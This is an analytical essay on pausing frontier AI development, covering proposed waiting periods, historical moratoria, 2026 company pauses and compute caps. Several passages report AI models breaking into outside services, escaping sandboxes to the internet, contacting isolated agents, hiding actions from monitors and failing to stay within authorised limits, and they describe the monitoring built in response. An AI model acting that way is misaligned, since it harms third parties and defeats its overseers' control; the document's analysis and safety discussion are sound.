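A waiting period is a short moratorium that restarts with every new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among its five principles for legislation. Companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data, and this causes little concern. The law needs to draw a line between that practice and models that build their successors without any human understanding the process.

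Amodei proposes an initial delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). A qualified agency could extend the delay substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

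If each new model takes T days of research to develop, and research must then stop for W days before the next cycle can begin, each cycle lengthens from T days to T + W. Progress therefore runs at T/(T + W) of its former speed. The table shows the loss of speed for a slow cycle and a fast one. Its last row covers a stricter rule from AI Futures Project, under which AI research could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

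| Wait | Speed lost, 180-day cycle | Speed lost, 30-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 32% |
| 60 days | 25% | 67% |
| 90 days | 33% | 75% |
| 9 months | 60% | 90% |

A fixed wait slows progress far more when research is fast. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast research becomes. AI Futures Project notes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement will happen have less reason to oppose such a rule, since they would expect it to change little.

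These percentages are upper bounds, because people and older models keep doing research during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Without any AI, research would still run at about half speed, so each day of waiting would lose half a day of progress. On a 180-day cycle, that reduces the loss of speed from 33% to 20% for a 90-day wait, and from 7% to 4% for a 14-day wait. On a 30-day cycle, researchers working at half speed would finish the next model in 60 days, before a 90-day wait ended, so the loss would be 50% rather than 75%.

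Even those figures are too high today because the older models remain available, but they could become too low if new models start doing nearly all the research and each is much better than the last.

The wording leaves some room for evasion. A company could make a series of small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the one before, or describe capability research as safety work. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, so it would prefer a rule that makes companies publish the code and results of research done with computing power set aside for safety. If a company used this allowance to make its models more capable, its rivals could read the research. Another risk of the exemption is that a model could help design the safeguards for its successors before anyone has finished examining it.

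### Too short, or harmful at any length

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait so small that it "very nearly makes me speechless". He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its own AI, which he calls optimistic, and he generously counts no progress during the waits. Six waits would then add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed legal wait. Häggström's moral complaint is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until his competitors have to. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally.

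Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a related criticism from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today." If AI shortened a research cycle from 180 days to 18, a 14-day wait would stretch it to 32 days and a 90-day wait to 108. Progress would still be faster than before, as Yoon argues, even with the longest wait Amodei initially proposes.

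Amodei answers that the 14-day delay is a small first step, that Anthropic may extend it, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately working on its successor. That gives people some time to study the model. Two weeks is probably enough to run prepared tests, but not to investigate a strange result thoroughly, and the delay ends whatever the testers have found. It becomes a real check only when combined with another of his principles, independent testing with government power to block an unsafe model.

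Other critics think any legal limit would do harm. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. A fixed wait is one of the rules less open to abuse, because it is the same for every frontier company and leaves officials little to decide. The complaint applies more to the agency's power to extend the wait, or to approval of models one by one, which a hostile government could use to punish a company it disliked.

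A more serious objection is that people would die during the delay whom superintelligence might have saved, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wants those deaths weighed against the risk. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 20% and thinks a year of research could halve it would expect a cut of 10 points, far more than enough. For someone who puts it at 0.5%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the danger entirely.

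### When the leader stops and the others don't

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that if the leaders pause, everyone takes more risks, because the followers catch up and careful companies lose the lead they need for monitoring and delays. The 2013 racing model predicts the same result when all capabilities are public.

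The effect of a pause depends heavily on the size of the lead. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leading American company paused alone for three months, it might well lose first place to another American company, but the United States would still be ahead of China.

Followers also depend partly on the leader. According to AI Futures Project, Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and might steal American algorithms, so an American slowdown would slow China too. This dependence makes catching up easier than overtaking. How much a slowdown would affect China is unclear, and the effect would shrink as Chinese research improved.

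In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander opposed making "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA) the main demand on AI companies. He wanted to keep open a fallback in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as early as they can, then use their lead to make it safe before releasing it at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same plan as openly racing to win, because both rest on the argument that "we are the good guys" and so we should accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, pointed out that Alexander still supports a global pause, which makes the practical disagreement smaller than it looks.

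Irving proposes that one company stop its capability research, announce this, and move the staff to safety and product work. If the others don't follow, it resumes, having lost only the time the trial took. It also doesn't have to negotiate a common definition of a pause before it begins. This resembles how firms sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each slows down as long as its rival does. But Irving warns that a promise to do this may be no easier to get from a company than a simple pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing. For example, three months without a release could mean that a rival has paused or that it is about to win.

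### What ends it

A pause with no exit condition lasts until investors, customers or politicians lose patience, and the models may be no safer by then than when it began. A pause with a fixed end date may also end before the models are any safer, though everyone knows the date in advance.

A moratorium can make restarting depend on test evidence. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains that Amodei favours checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer could not proceed until it showed that the model had specific safety properties.

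AI Futures Project would eventually limit risk itself, for example by requiring each company to keep existential risk below 1% per month, as estimated by independent assessors. If three companies each ran a separate 1% risk every month, the chance of disaster within a year would be about 30%. The group calls the 1% figure "enormously high" and proposes it only because it thinks racing at full speed would be worse.

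Two of its own researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, doubt that anyone can reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case. They fear companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, would lift its ban only with both scientific consensus and public support. Passing a test cannot show that the people exposed to the remaining risk are willing to bear it, but requiring public support addresses this. The statement does not specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus, or how much public support is enough. A stubborn minority of scientists might keep the ban in place for decades. A major medical cure might win over the public without making the models any safer, although lifting the ban would still require scientific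 consensus.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Congress could therefore end the pause by passing weak rules.

Consent seems better suited to choosing how much risk is acceptable, and a test to deciding whether a particular model meets that standard. Neither would necessarily satisfy Amodei, who opposes a pause because he fears China would ignore it, but also because he sees benefits in AI and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he wouldn't, better verification and a treaty with China would address only one of his objections.

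### What piles up in the meantime

During a training moratorium, companies can still make chips and build data centres, and people can still think of better algorithms. Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year, and better algorithms also double what each chip can achieve. After a one-year pause, a developer could train with four times the effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Without the pause, it might have trained several intermediate models before reaching that level, and researchers could have noticed new dangers in the weaker ones.

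Developers who accumulate chips and ideas during a pause can at most catch up to roughly where they would have been without it, so the pause still gains time, though it may gain less than its full length. If developers make up half the lost progress soon after restarting, a 12-month pause delays dangerous capabilities by only six months. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on what safety researchers accomplish during those 12 months.

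The AI Futures Project identifies two ways AI development could continue even under its strict version of a pause, in which all computing power goes to customers. Companies might generate training data and store it until the pause ends, and human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A wider ban could cover some of this work, but inspectors would find it harder to enforce.

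Developers could deal with the jump more directly by restarting gradually, increasing the size of their runs in steps and testing the model after each one. Shorter halts also make the jump smaller, because less effective compute builds up. At the growth rates above, even a complete halt in training would let it build up by only about 40% in 90 days and about 5% in 14 days.

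## Whether moratoria have held: nuclear tests, biology and the AI companies

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear bomb after almost three years without a test. It set off dozens more that autumn, including the most powerful in history. Soviet designers had kept working during the halt and had plenty to test when it ended.

The nuclear test moratorium is the closest of the older moratoria to a pause between AI rivals, because each side feared falling behind and could see little of what the other was preparing. Biologists have stopped dangerous work more successfully, though with far less money at stake.

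### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Fear of fallout led to the 1958 halt in nuclear testing. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific exploded with more than twice the expected force and dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Protests against testing grew over the next four years. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop. The United States and Britain kept testing. President Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to begin in Geneva. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the meantime, tested twice more in early November and then stopped as well.

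Each of the three governments declared that it would stop testing as long as the others did, but they never signed an agreement. Each monitored the others with its own instruments. Aircraft could collect debris from explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs had proposed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land. Nobody built it, because Washington wanted inspectors on Soviet soil and Moscow regarded them as spies.

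During the halt, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos also secretly carried out 35 small experiments in 1960 and 1961, each releasing nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower accepted that these safety checks were not weapons tests. A ban on large training runs would give AI developers a similar incentive to learn as much as they could from small ones.

At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to announce any test beforehand. France, which had made no promise to stop, exploded its first bomb about six weeks later. The moratorium ended during the 1961 Berlin crisis, when the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing and began a large series within two days. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while it was still negotiating. The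 United States tested underground within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that his country now knew "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium."

The halt was probably easy to keep at first, since all three countries had just tested and had results to study. But the value of a new series of tests grew each year, and nothing in the arrangement increased the penalty for breaking it. A country that prepared in secret would also get a head start.

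A narrower ban held much better. In August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no end date, and a country must give three months' notice to leave. The treaty leaves out underground tests, which had caused the dispute over inspections, so each country could check compliance from outside the others' borders. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

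The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground, most of them after 1963. Similarly, AI companies might comply with a moratorium on releasing models while competing just as hard inside their laboratories.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off. Two years later a simpler method of splicing genes made such work possible for many laboratories.

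In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself inside bacteria. To end the pause, they called for an international meeting early the next year and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, to consider drawing up guidelines.

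About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced most of the moratorium with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and strains of bacteria less able to survive outside them. The group still ruled out the most dangerous work. In June 1976 the NIH turned the scale into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. It began relaxing them within three years, as the feared accidents had not happened.

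No one is known to have broken the biologists' moratorium, although nobody inspected the laboratories. The field was small, and several signatories of the letter were giving up experiments they could have done themselves. Cheating also brought little reward, because biologists are rewarded for publishing discoveries, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. Once the guidelines were in force, the NIH could also cut off funding to anyone who broke them.

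Nobody was selling a product made with recombinant DNA in 1974. Investors and scientists founded Genentech in 1976, and several groups raced to clone the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said that they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Genentech and its partners built their insulin gene from chemicals, so the strictest rules on human DNA did not apply to them, and they won the race in 1978. The guidelines survived, but within about two years competition for a valuable product had led to a breach and revealed a loophole.

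### The American pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. In 2011 two groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and a dangerous flu strain, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

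On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It asked scientists who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily.

Checking was simple because the NIH could read the grant proposals. It halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for ten of them. An advisory board spent much of the pause reviewing risks and benefits. In December 2017 the health department introduced a panel to examine risky proposals one by one, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. By early 2019 the panel had cleared new work by both groups that had done the ferret experiments.

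The pause held because one funder controlled most of the activity. It covered only federally funded work, so a company or a foreign government could have paid for the same experiments. The definition also left room for argument. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether a project on bat coronaviruses, run by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance with a laboratory in Wuhan, fell under the pause. They accepted that it did not, as long as the group stopped work and reported the result if an altered virus grew much faster than expected. Officials and the nonprofit later disagreed about whether it had reported one such result in time.

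### How much the money changes

The biologists had advantages that AI companies lack. They were rewarded for openness and funded largely by governments, whereas an AI company can profit from a secret improvement and raise money from investors who want growth. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but warns that "commercial rivals rarely hold back". Its example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

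Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest stock-market debut on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The few hundred scientists involved in Asilomar wanted to publish first, but they had no comparable sums at stake. Asilomar shows that researchers can agree on precautions quickly, but it is poor evidence that companies would keep to a voluntary halt.

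The nuclear test ban is a better precedent for AI companies than the moratoria in biology. The Soviet and American governments had at least as much reason to cheat as an AI company has, but they kept the atmospheric ban because each could detect the other's violations. A moratorium could still work when companies stand to make large profits, though checking compliance becomes more important.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's revised pledge

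In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

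No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini. Elon Musk had signed the letter but launched his own AI company, xAI, by July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing the company's schedule, not agreeing to a pause. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail.

Berg and his colleagues had asked others to join them in giving up research they did themselves, whereas most signers of the 2023 letter did not run the training they wanted to stop. The signers also had no way to check whether a laboratory that said it had paused had done so, or to protect it from competitors that kept training.

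Later that year Anthropic adopted a pledge of its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, even if its rivals did not pause. In February 2026 a revised version dropped that unconditional commitment. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes the replacement. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has that lead.

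Under the new pledge, Anthropic would act like the leading team in the 2013 racing model, which is only as careful as its lead allows. The pledge is probably more believable than the old one because it never requires Anthropic to fall behind, but it restricts the company least when the race is closest. Dario Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a judgement that Anthropic alone would make.

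### OpenAI stops in August

The first long list of actual halts followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Before the break-in, the argument for pausing rested mostly on what future models might do.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them use tools to execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the suspended jobs one by one. On 7 August it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework.

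OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a wider slowdown. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs, evaluations and some work on Astra continued, but many other Astra jobs had to wait for more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to those systems first.

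The company used the time to separate risky jobs from the internet and to expand its monitoring. Automated detectors now examine the activity inside a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough checks. Staff are expected to halt a job if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, a continuing expense that a rival with weaker standards avoids.

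Nobody outside OpenAI could have used this pause to coordinate. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so rivals apparently learned of it only afterwards. OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. The postponed run began on 28 August, and Astra started to reach customers on 3 September.

### September's 11 days and the withheld model

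Less than a month after the large run began, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. This time the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped much of their internal use.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but this looks like a misprint. OpenAI said that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September.

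During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their enclosures, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors.

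One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Its programmers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising that it was dangerous, but they did not release a new version until after OpenAI's report. The pause therefore had a practical effect, and some of the benefit went to people with no connection to OpenAI.

The pause ended when OpenAI decided that its repairs, monitoring and shutdown systems were good enough. By then OpenAI had also barred live internet access during frontier training. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. Anyone holding back because OpenAI had stopped would have been misled during that time. This kind of lag weakens pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

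On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

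A company's own judgement about when to restart may also be unreliable. OpenAI decided in late August that its systems were secure enough for its largest run, and a model got out about three weeks later. The escape was small and may not have involved the same weakness, but the August exit test had still missed something important.

In late September the press reported that OpenAI had also shelved a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The original Astra stayed on the market. Outsiders can see that OpenAI has not released the new model, but they can see much less of what the company does with it internally. An internal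 advisory group may review decisions to move a model forward, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither body is independent of the organisation.

### Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. The delay is to last at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay did not follow an incident, and Amodei called it a proactive step to hold Anthropic to a higher standard.

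Most of the work concerns alignment and protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is transferring more than 100 others. The company is also building tightly restricted computing clusters. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. The total does not show how many were serious.

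Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Together with the 14-day waiting period, these steps apply to more stages of a model's development and deployment than a release ban would. But Anthropic still sells its existing models, and delaying one pretraining run does not prevent its researchers from improving algorithms or training older models further.

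Outsiders can see more of this delay than they could of OpenAI's. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices, and its researchers have already examined internal data and interviewed staff, so they are more likely than a journalist or a competitor to notice a large secret training run. But Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is satisfactory, and METR can inform that decision but not block a restart.

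### What Google and DeepSeek did meanwhile

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around the time OpenAI resumed training. By 18 November, Google had replaced Argon with Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* ranks the model third on a widely used index of AI ability, just behind larger, slower models. Google may have used the safeguards it considered necessary, but its release schedule shows no sign of a slowdown.

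DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, also kept releasing models. DeepSeek (2026) lists a full release of V4-Pro on 13 August, V4.1-Flash on 10 September and an update to Flash on 17 October. The company said that the smaller V4.1-Flash outperformed V4-Pro, its flagship, in outside tests, and it began to phase out V4-Pro about a month after its full release.

DeepSeek may be close to releasing a larger model, V4.1-Pro. *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, claims that DeepSeek had quietly begun testing it by 8 November. The evidence is that the model's score on one developer's private set of 50 tasks rose from 24 to 32. This is at most suggestive, because the developer could only infer which model was answering.

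Google and DeepSeek both kept releasing stronger models while OpenAI was holding one back. These releases came from work that began months earlier, so they don't show whether either company delayed a training run internally. If one had done so in October, the gap in its products might not appear until 2027.

There has been little time to respond to Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay later the same day. They proposed common standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people, but did not offer a matching delay. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, like a player in a stag hunt who might cooperate but cannot see the other hunter.

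### What restraint cost, and whom it served

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but has not quantified it. Since its products stayed on sale, the main loss was time. The August and September pauses totaled 25 days, and some training continued during the first. A company with a three-month lead over an American rival would lose a little over a quarter of that lead in 25 days and nearly half in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay. A rival that did not pause would catch up after about two delays of that length.

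Amodei describes a larger American lead over China, of 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. So for the next few months, an American company that pauses alone risks its own position much more than its country's.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reports, after dipping below their initial price of $83 the week before. The LessWrong scenario had imagined the company losing perhaps $2 billion of its value a day during a pause. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of how investors view a pause, because the price was already swinging and other news may have moved it. A short delay may also reassure investors who would sell if it grew to a year.

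The rise fits a suspicion that the companies benefit from restraint. In October 2025, before any of these pauses, David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win favourable rules. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The article also reports a harsher criticism from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincere and thinks this makes their work hypocritical. In his view, a company that warns of the danger while building AI gives everyone else permission to build it.

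Self-interest explains much of why OpenAI stopped to repair its systems, as the two-laboratory game would predict. A company whose models break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and frightened customers. But a developer acting from self-interest also restarts once its own risk has fallen far enough, even if the risk to everyone else is still high. Pauses of 11 days and two weeks are about as long as that motive would produce.

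Anthropic's delay fits less neatly, because no accident forced it. But model weights are among the company's most valuable property, and better protection against theft would be worth paying for even if AI posed no wider danger. Amodei openly argues that responsible conduct can be good for business. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says rivals then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this the "Race to the Top". If he is right, gains in talent and reputation offset part of what a company loses by pausing, and rivals have a selfish reason to pause too.

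That mechanism may work for monitoring and security, which a company can add while it continues to compete. It seems less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of training, and there is no sign in Google's or DeepSeek's release record that it did so this autumn. January will be a harder test for Anthropic. If its safety work is still unfinished and a competitor has moved ahead, extending the delay would make the company fall further behind, and better security and a good reputation would not easily make up for that.

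## How a compute cap works

A compute cap limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators would prefer to limit capability itself, but developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. They can work out how much computation the training will use, and larger runs have usually produced more capable models, so the cap uses computation as a rough substitute for capability.

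Computing power is easier to control than anything else that goes into an AI model. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it abroad in seconds, but a frontier training run needs many thousands of specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $31,000 in 2025, so 100,000 of them cost about $3 billion. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

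Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. This bottleneck may not last, because China has its own smaller supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

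### Two ways to count

The first method estimates training compute from the model, as roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about 4 more FLOP.

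The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that counted all 671 billion parameters would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 18.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, utilisation and running time. Utilisation is the share of top speed that chips reach in practice, which is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP a second, and achieves 40% utilisation. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so they reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 30% utilisation, the same run would take about 39 days.

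A chip also performs more operations per second when it works with less precise numbers. An H100 performs 989 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer could not lower its total by changing the number format.

### What to cap, and whom it favours

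Imagine company A has a million of these chips and company B has 200,000. The table shows the largest run each could complete in 90 days at 40% utilisation under three possible caps.

| Rule | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP for any one run | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 200,000 chips for each developer | 6.2 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 5% of each developer's chips | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^25 |

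A cap on the compute used in a single training run helps a follower that has enough chips to reach the cap. A leader with five times the follower's compute can no longer train a bigger model, but it can train five models in the time the follower trains one and keep the best. The cap does little for a start-up with 1,000 chips, which would need about eight years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

Capping each developer's total compute removes company A's remaining advantage, so it favours smaller companies. It also gives A a reason to split into five companies that share their research.

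AI Futures Project proposes limiting shares instead. Each developer would have to use perhaps 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. The safety quota addresses the risk that developers short of computing power will cut back on safety, a concern raised by the model from Jensen and colleagues. To keep the work of serving customers from helping to train the next model, companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. The rule treats all frontier companies equally, as a fixed waiting period does, but equal percentages preserve A's five-to-one lead over B.

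A cap on each country's stock of chips helps the country with the fewest chips if every country gets the same limit, but preserves the leader's lead if each country has to stay at its present level. Within a country, a fixed stock favours whoever can pay most for it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably used under half. The leading laboratories could therefore keep growing for a while under a national cap by outbidding everyone else.

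Regulators could also limit how fast capability or compute grows. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the world might agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. Such a limit restricts only the leader and lets followers catch up at any speed. If each developer could instead increase its own compute by the same percentage each year, the leader would stay ahead. Turning OpenAI's proposed capability limit into a limit on FLOP requires a guess about how fast algorithms will improve.

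### Laws that count compute without capping it

No cap on training compute is in force in the European Union or the United States, but both have laws that use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Developers who exceed it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

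A threshold forbids nothing, so setting one too low does less harm than setting a cap too low. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Under the AI Act, the developers of those models would face more paperwork, but a cap at the same level would prevent all of the models from being built. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also use compute as one sign that a developer could have foreseen the harm its model did.

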